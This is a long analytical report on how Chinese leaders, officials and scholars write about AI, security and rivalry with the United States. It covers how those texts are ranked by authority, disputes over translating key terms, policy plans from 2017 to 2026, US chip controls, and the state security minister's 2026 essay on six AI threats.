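# Chinese official and academic writing on AI and strategic competition, and what it shows about perceived threats

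## How Chinese statements on AI are produced, ranked and translated

Chinese officials, military officers, academics and engineers discuss artificial intelligence (AI) in speeches, plans, newspaper commentaries, military essays, research reports and scholarly articles. Much of this writing concerns national security and rivalry with the United States. Foreign governments and researchers read it closely because they have few other sources. The Politburo, the two dozen people at the top of the Chinese Communist Party, deliberates in private, and officials circulate internal reports that outsiders do not see.

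These texts are difficult to use as evidence of what Beijing fears. Their writers differ greatly in how far they speak for anyone but themselves, and a few of the most important Chinese terms have more than one good English translation.

### Threat perception and its objects

Threat perception means what decision-makers believe could seriously harm them, how likely they think that harm is, and whom or what they hold responsible. Few Chinese texts on AI address all three. In April 2025 Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, told the Politburo that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges". He did not specify a harm, say how likely it was or blame anyone, at least in the account by the state news agency Xinhua. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated that account as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

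"Risk" in a Chinese statement on AI could refer to at least five fears: that a rival may use AI against China, that a rival may deny China the technology, that China may fall behind (whether or not a rival causes it), that AI may disrupt Chinese society from within, and that AI may escape human control, whoever built it.

The fear of a rival's AI is the easiest to find. In the army newspaper, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defense University urged readers to guard against an adversary's surprise strike with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work (Rong and Hu (2025), *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*). The civilian scholars Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong worried more about cognitive warfare, or attempts to shape what a population or an army believes. According to Arcesati and Creemers, in *Chinese Assessments of AI*, a 2024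 commentary on newly translated texts, Huang and Yao also expected generative AI to divide the world into haves and have-nots, with China at risk of being among the have-nots. This fear of falling behind could be justified even if no foreign government acted against China.

China's 2024 AI safety framework also lists a domestic risk, that of "challenging the traditional social order". The passage, translated in China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024), mentions disruption to employment, reproduction and education. In *Shooting the Suns*, an essay in The Ideas Letter, Nicholas Bequelin of Yale Law School traces this kind of concern to the Party's view that society is inherently unstable and needs constant management to avert *luan*, or chaos. He says the Party learned this from the Soviet collapse and the protests of 1989.

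Loss of human control over AI is the fear most familiar from Western debates on AI safety. Discussions of it usually also mention artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Recursive self-improvement might produce a system that people can no longer supervise. Rong and Hu also raise the supervision problem, in the same article that discusses the surprise strike.

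These fears call for different policies. Fear of denial is a reason to build chip factories, fear of falling behind is a reason to speed up, and fear of losing control is a reason to test, monitor and perhaps slow down. But authors mix them freely. A single article by Huang and Yao covers foreign influence, data leaks, military surprises, crime, mass unemployment and the gap with the United States. Counting how often a text mentions "risk" therefore reveals very little.

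This mixing has a basis in doctrine. According to China Leadership Monitor, the military had the main responsibility for protecting the country before Xi established the National Security Commission in 2013. In 2014 Xi set out "holistic national security", which treats political, economic, technological, military and other kinds of security as a whole. A government white paper restated it in May 2025. Political security, which means the security of Communist Party rule, the socialist system and official ideology, ranks first.

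"National security" in a Chinese text on AI need not involve a foreign enemy. An early example is a white paper on AI security by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. The white paper lists both new military strike forces and "hidden dangers" from AI's effect on public opinion among the risks to national security. Elsa Kania, one of the specialists who discussed the paper in DigiChina's *Online Symposium*, expected the government to treat even job losses from automation as a threat to the regime.

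### Chokepoints and American chip controls

Chinese officials have specific terms for the technologies they fear being denied. A chokepoint technology (卡脖子, literally "seizing by the neck") is a foreign-controlled input that a rival can cut off. Center for Strategic Translation's *Safeguard Technological Security* defines a second term, "key core technologies", as those that are expected to give critical strategic advantages to the countries that control them, and adds that leaders use the phrase mostly for things that Chinese firms cannot make without foreign parts or expertise. The idea predates the present dispute. In 2006 the State Council, China's cabinet, declared that "real core technologies cannot be bought" in fields vital to the economy and national security, a line that Center for Strategic Translation's *Key Core Technologies* quotes as typical of its time.

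Before 2018 American rules let firms across the semiconductor supply chain sell a range of products and services in China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. From October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of the advanced chips used to train and run large AI models, with the stated aim of keeping as large a lead as possible. The US Commerce Department relaxed this policy in January 2026, when it began to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). On 16 November 2026 it issued a rule aimed at companies that get around the controls by renting chips in other countries. Exporters will need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if it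 gives companies with headquarters or parents in China more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Chinese complaints about dependence on foreign technology refer to different things depending on their date. Around 2013 the worry was surveillance through American routers and operating systems, and Chinese commentators nicknamed eight American companies, including Cisco and Microsoft, the "Eight Guardian Warriors". In a 2016 speech quoted in The China Project's *China and the Eight Guardian Warriors of American tech* (2017), Xi still said that core technologies in key fields were "under others' control". Since 2022 the same language has mostly referred to chips.

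### How the texts come about

Xi made his 2025 remarks at a "collective study session", which the Politburo holds roughly every six weeks, usually after a full meeting. An outside expert lectures, the members discuss, Xi speaks, and Xinhua publishes a summary. The 2025 session was the second on AI, after one in October 2018. *Translation* (2018), from Stanford University's DigiChina project on Chinese technology policy, cites the scholar Yiyi Lu's view that the sessions teach the leaders, signal preferences to lower officials and help build consensus at the top. DigiChina also warns that official media often give much less detail in English than in Chinese.

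Newspaper commentary can be a collective product too. Many Party bodies keep writing teams that publish under an invented person's name, usually a pun on the body behind it. "Zhong Sheng", for example, sounds like "voice of China" or "voice of the centre". Few people besides insiders recognise the name. According to Tsai and Kao's *Secret Codes of Political Propaganda* (2013), Party bodies use these names to hide disputes within the Party from outsiders and to soften the reaction of readers tired of dogma. China Media Project's *The Repetition Complex* (2025) lists "Wang Xingping", a name that signals commentary from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator that oversees chatbots.

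### The ladder of authority

The standard method for ranking these texts comes from the study of military crises. In *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, Godwin and Miller (2013) ranked Chinese statements by the institutional standing of their issuers, then traced the wording from lower- to higher-ranking issuers before past conflicts. In the 1978–79 border crisis with Vietnam, regional officials made the first protests. By December the *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, was warning that Hanoi would get the punishment it deserved, and in February a government statement announced the attack. Chinese writing on AI can't be checked against later actions in this way, so the ranking is a better guide to whose view a text represents than to what will happen next.

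A speech by the general secretary ranks highest. A version in Chinese media is always authoritative, because officials have vetted it. The speech commits the whole system to a direction. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* describes how a Politburo readout called for attention to general AI in April 2023, and how the Beijing city government issued plans for computing power, data and research within weeks. A speech seldom commits anyone to a budget, a deadline or a ranking of dangers. After Xi called for faster lawmaking on AI in 2025, two analysts at the consultancy Concordia AI were unsure whether anything would move faster, since the standards bodies already had detailed workplans.

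Documents of the Central Committee or the State Council rank next, and in practice they bind officials more tightly than speeches do because they assign tasks. The State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 aims for 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and local officials' careers depend on such targets. Readers cannot get a frank estimate of danger from these documents, because the drafters write to mobilise people and the threats they mention help justify the tasks.

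A minister who signs an article commits the ministry to its contents. Leaders are expected to keep to a common position, at least on foreign policy, so a minister is unlikely to contradict the Politburo in print. But a minister also has a portfolio to promote and cannot commit colleagues to a view. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, wrote about AI mainly as a matter of joining brains to computers, which reflects Wu's interests more than the cabinet's.

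The authority of a commentary in a Party newspaper or journal depends more on its form than on which publication prints it. In the *People's Daily*, an editorial or an article signed "commentator" represents the views of the paper and, through it, the Central Committee, while most other items do not. Articles signed with pen names rank in between, but specialists disagree about how high. Swaine (2014) called them "quasi-authoritative" in *Chinese Views and Commentary on the East China Sea*. According to an update to The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017), Swaine later reclassified the pen name Zhong Sheng as, at best, a prominent kind of non-authoritative source. Specialists also disagree about "special commentator" articles, which Tsai and Kao rank above ordinary commentator articles and Godwin and Miller rank below them. A pen-name article can show that some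 department wants a view to circulate, but it cannot commit the leadership to acting on that view.

The same specialists disagree about the standing of the army newspaper, *Liberation Army Daily*. Swaine counts its editorials as authoritative, like those of the *People's Daily*, while Godwin and Miller rank them at least a step lower. None of them would give a signed essay the same standing as an editorial, and Rong and Hu's essay appeared on page 7, in a discussion column. Hu was a major general who designed the army's first large computer wargaming system, so the essay is good evidence that serious people in the military were thinking about AGI by January 2025. But it does not commit the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and its English translator found no visible follow-up to its larger claims.

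Think-tank reports are not binding, though they may show where regulation is heading. They are also bids for influence. When CAICT published its white paper, no single regulator was responsible for AI, and Paul Triolo and Charlotte Stix saw the paper as part of a growing competition among government bodies for a leading role. A journal article represents only its authors' views. Huang is a professor of journalism and Yao was a master's student, yet their article reached English readers in the same set as a State Council readout, and it is easy to quote the two as if they had equal authority.

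Posts by individuals rank last, and the *Global Times* belongs near them despite its state ownership, because it is a commercial paper that does not represent its parent, the *People's Daily*. Journalists have often missed this. In 2016, after President-elect Donald Trump spoke by phone with Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, *The Guardian* based a headline about taking Taiwan by force on a *Global Times* editorial. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss still sees some use in such material because it shows what pressure the government will tolerate and where the limits of debate lie, and a deletion shows that someone crossed them.

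Technical standards matter more than their low political rank suggests, because no company can legally launch a chatbot in China without passing them. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) reports that standards the internet regulator released in March 2025 require developers to keep at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" listed first. This list is some of the best evidence of what officials will actually enforce.

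### One phrase, two translations

At both study sessions Xi said that AI must be 安全、可靠、可控 (*anquan, kekao, kekong*). *Kekao* means "reliable" and is easy to translate. Chinese uses *anquan* for both "safety" and "security", and *kekong* means "controllable" but leaves open who has control.

In an English report on the Chinese news site dbw.cn (2018), Xi asked for AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable". DigiChina translated the same words as "secure, reliable, and controllable". Both translations are correct. A reader of the "safe" version will probably conclude that Xi worries about machines that malfunction or escape human control, and may see room for common rules with Washington. The "secure" version suggests AI that no hostile power can penetrate or switch off, which points towards self-reliance and more rivalry.

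The history of the phrase *anquan kekong*, "secure and controllable", supports translating *anquan* as "secure". For years the phrase was the slogan of a campaign to free Chinese networks from foreign technology. Banking rules of 2014 applied it by requiring locally owned intellectual property, a controllable supply chain and source code deposited with the regulator. Brookings' *China as a "Cyber Great Power"* (2021) reports that industry ministry officials complained that foreign networks tended not to be "controllable" and wanted Chinese ones that were "independent and controllable" (自主可控).

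The 2025 readout gives better grounds for translating the disputed phrase as "safe". The phrase closes a passage on monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In a separate paragraph on chips and basic software, Xi uses "independent and controllable", the standard term for freedom from foreign suppliers. He could have used that term in both places if he had meant the same thing. In 2018 the disputed phrase appeared in the same sentence as "national security", so the context is much less conclusive.

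Even the word "safe" doesn't specify which dangers Xi had in mind. Contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2025 session interpreted the same few paragraphs differently. Scott Singer saw Xi's most direct acknowledgment yet of AI safety concerns. Triolo concluded from the lines on chips that the leadership likely saw falling behind as an existential threat. Helen Toner was struck by how little had changed since 2018 and by the absence of AGI and superintelligence.

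The meaning of *anquan* is also disputed more broadly. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese AI companies signed a pledge on *anquan*, which the English version translated as "safety and security". Singer took this as a sign that developers in both countries agree on the need for safeguards against catastrophic risks. China Media Project replied that ten of the signatories had also helped to write the standards that put socialist values first, and that this was probably a better guide to what they meant by the word. The pledge and the censorship rules may both be sincerely meant, but a regulator enforces only the rules.

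### AGI and loss of control

The usual Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), can also mean general-purpose AI, or systems that do many ordinary jobs. To Bequelin, *tongyong* suggests something in wide use. In April 2023, the Politburo used the term when it asked officials to attach importance to developing the technology and to preventing risks. Jiang and Feng, reporting for the *South China Morning Post*, wrote "AGI" and said China's leaders had publicly expressed concerns about it. Heide wrote "general artificial intelligence" and described a new industrial priority, held back by a shortage of computing power. The city plans that followed mostly support Heide's reading, although they also expressed interest in aligning AI systems with human intentions.

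Whether a translator renders the Chinese term as "AGI" or "general-purpose AI" can greatly change what a document appears to show about China's aims. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues from policy documents that China is pursuing AGI in earnest. Rong and Hu's translator objects that much of this evidence fits general-purpose AI better. A reader raised the same objection to the online post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*. Sometimes an author makes the meaning clear, as Rong and Hu do by spelling out the Chinese term once and then using the English letters "AGI" for machine intelligence on a par with humans'.

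The term 失控 (*shikong*), "loss of control", is ambiguous. In the strict sense, it means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. But Chinese writers also use it for vehicles, crowds and epidemics, and the word itself does not specify who has lost control of what. An official who warns of *shikong* may mean a machine that resists shutdown or a rumour that spreads faster than censors can delete it.

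*Shikong* (loss of control) became more prominent in 2025, when the second version of the safety framework made preventing it part of a governing principle. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes growing concern about losing control of AI itself. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory explained the revision in a commentary on the internet regulator's website, and China Daily reported him as saying that the framework protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. His sentence combines human survival, which belongs to the strict sense of *shikong*, with social stability, which was a Party concern long before AI.

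## Leaders' speeches, plans and white papers for the home audience

When Chinese leaders address their own officials and scientists about AI, they usually discuss foreign competition before any danger from the technology itself. The State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan set this order in July 2017. It begins by calling AI "a new focus of international competition" and describes the major developed countries as using it to raise their competitiveness and protect their national security. It then covers economic growth, better public services and AI's dangers, in that order. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) has one paragraph on the dangers, which lists changes to employment, disruption of law and social theory, violations of privacy and problems in international relations.

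The plan also conceded that China lagged behind the developed countries. China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms, high-end chips and software, and it had far fewer leading specialists than it needed. The plan described the gap there as China's own weakness, without accusing anyone of withholding technology. Its main goals respond to that weakness. China was to match the leading countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025 and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The plan also called for the first laws and ethical norms, and a capacity to assess and control AI, by 2025, but set no numerical targets for these.

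The 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan told officials to concentrate on AI's risks to employment in the near term and to social ethics in the long term. Fear of disorder was at least as much a reason to use AI as to restrain it. The plan expected AI to detect changes in the mood of groups early enough for officials to react, and called its role in keeping society stable irreplaceable.

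The plan comes closest to raising loss of control when it lists "robot alienation", beside safety supervision, as a problem for international study. It does not explain the term. In Marxist vocabulary, alienation happens when things that people have made come to dominate them, so the phrase could describe machines that escape human control, but it could also describe what robots do to workers.

In April 2023, a Politburo readout on the economy included one sentence on 通用人工智能, which can mean AGI or general-purpose AI. In it, the Politburo also asked officials to foster an environment for innovation and prevent risks, but did not identify those risks or mention another country. The Politburo met five months after ChatGPT's release, so its members may well have had more capable machines in mind. But officials also use "general-purpose" in its ordinary sense. In a later plan for AI in manufacturing,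 translated by CSET, they called for the deep use of three to five general-purpose large models in industry, which plainly means models that can do many jobs.

### The study session and white paper of 2025

Xi's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025 roughly followed the order of the 2017 plan. Xi asked members to face up to China's shortcomings, win an advantage through breakthroughs in theory, methods and tools, and master high-end chips and basic software. He then covered industrial use, data, computing power, government purchasing and education. The "unprecedented risks" came in the second-last paragraph of the summary that CSET translated, followed only by international cooperation. Xi balanced them with an unprecedented opportunity in the same sentence.

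As a remedy, Xi wanted systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The State Council had already asked for an early-warning mechanism in 2017. A study session lasts about two hours, and Xinhua reduced this one to eight paragraphs, so the order and proportions of the topics may reflect its editors' choices as well as Xi's. Outsiders examine the wording closely partly because, as ChinaTalk points out, Xi has made very few direct statements on AI.

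Xi did not name the United States, but he implied it when he called for an "independent and controllable" system of AI chips and software, since American companies and rules dominated the supply of both. Sinocism's *April Politburo study session*, a newsletter's translation and commentary, took the passage as more bad news for Nvidia's business in China. If Beijing fears being cut off, it has less reason to welcome American chips than if it worried only about a shortage, because each purchase deepens its dependence. That fear would remain even if Washington relaxed its export controls, as it did in January 2026.

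*China's National Security in the New Era*, a white paper that the State Council Information Office published on 12 May 2025, is much more explicit about who threatens China. *China Issues a White Paper Concerning National Security* (Goto, 2025), a commentary from Japan's defence research institute, describes it as the first document of its kind that Beijing had made public. The government writes its white papers, 173 of them since 1991, for readers at home and abroad, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *White Paper Offers Chinese Wisdom at the Crossroads of History*. This time it issued a short English abstract instead of a full translation, which may mean that foreign readers mattered less than usual. *New White Paper* (Erickson, 2025) reproduces the Chinese text with a rough English version.

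The document ranks political security first and calls it the "lifeline" of national security. It tells officials to stop non-political risks from turning into political ones. Almost any effect of AI could fall under that instruction, including unemployment, fraud and faked video, if it threatened to turn people against the Party. AI is listed between biology and data among the twenty fields that national security covers.

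The paper's main statement on AI's dangers is in its survey of the world, which says that AI, quantum technology and biotechnology bring risks that are hard to predict, affect the security and stability of every country and could even reshape global security. It blames no government for these risks. Its accusations are in other passages, which say that "Western anti-China forces" try to contain China, infiltrate it and instigate "colour revolutions", the usual name for popular uprisings that Beijing attributes to foreign sponsors. The paper does not link these accusations to AI, although Beijing may well fear that AI could be used for subversion.

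The paper names the United States when it condemns US tariffs, and again in a passage on bilateral relations, where it rejects any attempt to deal with China from a "position of strength". On export controls and "technology wars" it refers only to 个别国家, "a few countries". It nevertheless gives denial of technology a special status. China's right to development is one of the four red lines that the paper tells Washington not to challenge, along with Taiwan, the country's political path and system, and democracy and human rights. The paper opposes the abuse of export controls in a passage defending that right. It gives no comparable status to any risk from AI itself, and it does not mention AGI, superintelligence or loss of control.

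Goto finds both "confidence" and "anxiety" in the white paper, and its passages on technology show both. The white paper celebrates China's rise from 34th to 11th place in the Global Innovation Index between 2012 and 2024, but also admits that others still control some key core technologies.

### Adoption targets and the Five-Year Plan

Three months later the State Council turned to putting AI to use. It completed the AI Plus plan on 21 August 2025 and published it on 26 August, according to CSET's *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025). The plan covers science and technology, industry, consumption, public well-being, government and international cooperation. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025) gives the plan's best-known targets as a "penetration rate" for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices of more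 than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. These targets do not measure how capable Chinese models are or how far they trail American ones. The State Council expects a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035.

Safety comes near the end of the plan. According to the summary in Geopolitechs' *China releases AI plus policy*, the State Council calls for progress on AI legislation, better systems of security assessment and filing (under which companies register their systems with a regulator), and rules that vary with the level of risk. These are real controls, but the plan's headline numbers all concern the use of AI.

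Such targets imply that the danger is slow adoption. But State Council plans nearly always have targets, and this one can be explained as ordinary economic policy. Some concerns are also easier to set targets for than others. Officials can count AI agents in offices and factories, but they would struggle to set a yearly target for preventing a catastrophe that has never happened. The targets are good evidence of what local officials will work on, but weaker evidence of what the leadership fears most.

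A link between adoption and American controls is still plausible. TechRadar's *Xi Jinping says 'epoch-making technological transformation' of AI can change the human* (2026), a report on Xi's first formal meeting with ministers that year, suggested that Beijing expects better software and wide use at home to make up for foreign restrictions on hardware. A country that cannot buy enough of the best chips can try to get more out of the models it has. The State Council's emphasis on open-source AI, which CSET highlights, fits this approach because companies can adapt and run an open model without each paying to train its own.

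The 15th Five-Year Plan covers 2026 to 2030, so it ends in the year set for the AI Plus target of 90 percent and the 2017 plan's goal of world leadership. Xi has called these years the crucial period for making China a power in science and technology by 2035. He grouped the work into frontier fields (AI, quantum technology and the life sciences), key fields (integrated circuits and advanced manufacturing) and strategic domains (the deep sea, deep space and the deep earth). This list puts AI in a very broad programme of catching up and moving ahead, and it does not single out AGI.

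### Xi's speech of 8 July 2026

Xi set out these priorities in Beijing on 8 July 2026, at a joint meeting of the national science awards, the two national academies and the China Association for Science and Technology. The official English report, Xinhua's *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026), opened with self-reliance. *Xi's 6-Point Agenda for China's Science & Technology Advancement*, which includes a translation by the newsletter Tracking People's Daily, shows that the first problems Xi raised were domestic: too little original innovation in some fields, a poorly structured pool of talent and inefficient spending. He then made six points on organising research, linking it to industry, training young scientists, spending money well, evaluating research, and ethics and security.

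Xi addressed AI's dangers under the sixth, saying that the "double-edged sword" effect of AI and other frontier technologies was becoming increasingly apparent as they spread. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) called this a rhetorical escalation from warning that AI might go wrong to warning that it is going wrong.

The wording supports this reading less than it first appears to. Fourteen months earlier, the white paper had already said that the "double-edged sword" effect of the new technological revolution was standing out (突显), and Xi's phrase, 日益显现 ("increasingly apparent"), is no stronger. The more important change is that the warning had moved from a government information office to a speech by the general secretary. Xinhua's *Xi's speech at national sci-tech conference published* (2026) reported within a week that the People's Publishing House had issued the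 speech as a booklet. Officials now have good reason to repeat the warning, but that does not show that Xi had become more frightened since 2025.

The measures Xi proposed also don't clearly show which threat he feared. He asked for clearer ethical standards in AI and the life sciences, for risk assessment, monitoring and emergency response, and for better protection of critical sites and facilities. Monitoring could help with a system that behaves unpredictably, while guarding facilities is a more natural response to sabotage, espionage or cyberattack. He also wanted China to have more influence over international rules. Nine days later, in *Full text*, Xi (2026) asked an audience that included foreign guests how people were to "get along with thinking machines", which is more direct than anything in the six points for Chinese scientists.

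Xi's remarks do not mention the United States either. Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, referred to rivalry when he addressed the science association separately. Tracking People's Daily quotes him as describing an intense and complex situation of "major-country competition". The leadership was evidently thinking about foreign rivalry, and Xi may have left out the United States for reasons of rank and diplomacy.

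The table compares the texts that set out the leadership's general position. It leaves out AI Plus and the Five-Year Plan, which mainly assign tasks.

| Text | Danger or weakness that comes first | How the United States appears | AGI, ASI or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI development plan, July 2017 | Losing an international competition | As one of the "developed countries" | "Robot alienation", as a subject for study |
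| Politburo meeting, April 2023 | None specified | Not at all | 通用人工智能, as something to develop |
| Politburo study session, April 2025 | Shortcomings in theory, chips and basic software | By implication, in the call for independent chips | A call for "controllable" AI |
| National security white paper, May 2025 | Threats to Party rule | By name, over tariffs and bilateral relations | None |
| Xi's speech, 8 July 2026 | Weak original innovation at home | By implication, in the call for self-reliance | A call for "controllable" technology |

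### "Coordinate development and security"

Xi's sixth point in July 2026 includes a requirement that officials "coordinate development and security" (统筹发展和安全), a formula found throughout Chinese policy. The verb, *tongchou*, means to plan several things as a whole, and it does not specify which takes priority when they conflict. The white paper called the formula a major principle of government and also applied it to food, energy, local debt and the property market, so its appearance in a text on AI does not indicate special alarm.

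The white paper could be read to mean that security limits development. It calls a high level of security the "premise" of development and tells officials to define the boundaries of security and hold a bottom line. For AI, it gives development and security equal weight, proposes a system of supervision and assessment, and promises faster work on legislation.

The formula can also mean that falling behind is itself the main insecurity. The best evidence is the statement in the same chapter of the white paper that 不发展是最大的不安全, "not developing is the greatest insecurity". Here *anquan* can only mean "security", not "safety". The paper adds that stagnation would weaken the foundations of security. Its wording seems designed to avoid choosing between development and security. It calls development the "first task" (第一要务) and national security a "matter of first importance" (头等大事), and it extends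 the old slogan that development is the "hard truth" to security as well.

Since the white paper supports both readings, a more useful question is what would make Beijing slow down. If security really limited development, the texts ought to contain some condition under which development has to wait. The white paper does say that the intensity of reform and the speed of development should match what society can bear. But it says this in the same paragraph as the sentence on not developing, and the aim is to avoid social unrest. Neither Xi's remarks of April 2025 nor his six points of July 2026 include a level of AI capability at which developers should pause.

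The controls that do appear, such as the assessments and filings in AI Plus, apply to particular systems and uses. A regulator could use such rules to keep a chatbot off the market without slowing the national effort. The formula is therefore best understood as letting fear of falling behind set the overall pace, while concern for security restricts what companies may release. After a serious accident, the leadership could order a general slowdown and consistently justify it under the same slogan, as coordinating development and security.

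### Chips, jobs and data

The leadership's instructions to officials on related subjects help to show how it ranks these concerns. Chips receive the most consistent attention. In the 2017 plan they were one item in a long list of weaknesses. By April 2025 high-end chips were the first "core technology" that Xi named, and in July 2026 he included integrated circuits among the fields for major state projects. The white paper called for an all-out effort on chips, industrial software, basic materials and crop seeds, where China depends on others, but for "forward-looking" preparation in AI and quantum information, evidently on the view that China could still take an early lead there.

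That list includes crop seeds, a reminder that the fear of being cut off is much older and broader than the contest over AI. The fear may also be spreading. In July 2026 Xi asked for a more self-reliant supply of advanced scientific instruments, scientific data and even scientific journals. Training a language model doesn't require domestic journals, so Xi was presumably thinking of a future in which Chinese scientists lose access to foreign research as well as foreign chips.

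In the same speech, Xi called for self-reliance but warned local governments against chasing fashionable fields and duplicating one another's industries. He also complained that research money was wasted and that few discoveries reached the market. Concern about unused research gives the leadership a domestic reason to set adoption targets and push AI into factories, whatever the United States does.

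Jobs get less attention, and mostly in government documents. The 2017 plan calls for retraining people in simple, repetitive work. The white paper asks officials to handle the relationship between "technology and employment", along with that between capital and labour, in a passage about balancing industrial growth with social stability. Xinhua's summary of the April 2025 session and the six points of July 2026 do not mention employment. This does not show that Xi is unconcerned, because both texts deal with science and technology policy, and a speech to scientists is an unlikely place for a warning about unemployment. The government documents show that officials regard job losses as a question of stability as well as welfare, which gives them a motive to manage the disruption and to say little about it in public.

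The leadership sounds far more confident about data. The State Council counted China's massive data resources among its advantages in 2017, and Xi told the Politburo in 2025 that they were abundant. He wanted officials to open and share more of them. The white paper, which covers security, focuses more on guarding data. It lists six mechanisms for doing so, including security reviews, export controls and "reciprocal countermeasures" against foreign governments, and describes China as a victim of international cyberattacks. Officials must therefore release data to help Chinese AI companies and also keep it from foreigners, and which duty applies depends largely on who is asking for the data.

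## The state security minister's essays on AI

Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, has specified how AI could harm China and who would be to blame, which Xi's speeches rarely do. His ministry runs China's foreign intelligence service and its secret police. On 13 September 2026 *China Cyberspace*, a magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China, posted a signed essay in which Chen listed six threats from AI. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), a New York Times report in Spanish, calls the essay the most detailed and highest-level account yet of how Beijing sees AI's security risks.

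The ministry had posted about AI before this essay, in late 2023, and Chen had written for the same magazine in September 2023 and September 2025. *„Amenință direct securitatea noastră”. Agenția de spionaj a Chinei avertizează*, Antena 3's Romanian summary of a Financial Times report, nevertheless describes the essay as the ministry's first public statement on AI. According to Trivium China (2026), the ministry also warned in April 2026 about data poisoning, the planting of false or harmful material in the data a model learns from.

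The essay appeared one day after Dario Amodei, head of the American company Anthropic, called for slower development of the most advanced models, and eleven days before Xi was due to meet Donald Trump in Washington. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit found no sign that anyone had coordinated the timing with the American appeals, which Chen did not mention. The essay also ran in the magazine's eighth issue of 2026, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰，促建立並完善安監平台* (2026), so Chen had probably finished it before Amodei's appeal, though he may still have had the summit in mind.

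Chen began with competition, as the leadership's texts do. In *2026*, translated by Cowhig (2026), he calls AI the main arena of global technological competition and sets out Xi's guidance under eight headings before he turns to any threat. The first heading makes AI a strategic industry. The second treats innovation as the primary driving force and security as the "baseline requirement". Chen kept innovation ahead of security, although as security minister he has perhaps the strongest professional reason in the government to reverse that order.

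### The six threats

Chen puts political security first. He writes that "hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives use faked audio and video, generated text and images, and "smart water armies" to spread political rumours and stir up antagonism. "Water army" is Chinese slang for a crowd of paid online commenters, and a smart one is automated. UDN's *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅 強調「堅持黨的全面領導」*, a Taiwanese report with long extracts, shows that Chen thinks AI adds to the threat by letting propagandists produce rumours more cheaply and in greater numbers. He calls the result public-opinion warfare and cognitive warfare, and says it directly threatens China's political system and official ideology. In Infobae, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of a fake in which Xi appears to make an announcement he never made.

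Chen links Western infiltration to AI, whereas the national security white paper of May 2025 accused the West of infiltration without making that link. He lists this threat first, but the ranking reveals little, because official doctrine already puts political security first and a minister would need an extraordinary reason to put anything above it.

The second threat is cyberattack. Chen argues that AI makes it much faster to find software flaws and write malicious code, and that hacking has entered a phase of "AI versus AI", with both attack and defence fully automated. He says this endangers China's critical information infrastructure, meaning the networks behind services such as power, banking and transport, because some countries and organisations can now find flaws in bulk, link them into a route through a network and complete a complicated break-in. His second reason is that attacks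 have become cheaper and need less skill. Chen does not say whether he worries more about a few powerful adversaries or a large number of weak ones.

The third threat is espionage. Chen says foreign intelligence agencies use AI to crawl websites, mine data and profile individuals, and so collect state data, trade secrets and personal information. He also blames some users in China for putting sensitive material into foreign AI products and sending data abroad, which causes large-scale leaks even without any action by spies. Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’* adds that recent allegations against Chinese technology companies had already drawn attention to where AI queries go.

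The fourth threat is technological monopoly. Chen says that "relevant countries", which can only mean the United States and its partners, exploit their lead in basic theory, model design and computing power in the name of national security. He lists their methods as including technology controls, domination of industry standards, "closed-source ecosystems" (AI systems whose developers keep the underlying model to themselves) and entity lists (official lists of foreign organisations that exporters may not freely supply). He says this stops other countries from importing advanced equipment or improving their own technology, and splits the global supply chain.

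Under the first threat, Chen writes of attacks on "us" and "our" political security, but under the fourth, the injured parties are the world's AI industry and "relevant countries", a phrase he reuses here for the countries being denied technology. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* quotes the passage and interprets it as criticism of the United States, which Chen does not name. Presenting the grievance as a general one lets Chen invite developing countries to share it and avoid admitting how much the controls hurt China.

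The fifth threat, to "social governance", comes from AI developing faster than law, ethics and regulation, rather than from a foreign adversary. In the extracts that etnet published, Chen mentions "black box" algorithms, poisoned data that may amplify existing prejudices, misuse of personal information that could destroy users' trust, and automated decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible. *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), an article for foreign readers in the state newspaper China Daily, highlighted this threat in its subheading, which was about technology outpacing existing laws. Foreign news agencies led instead with subversion and hacking.

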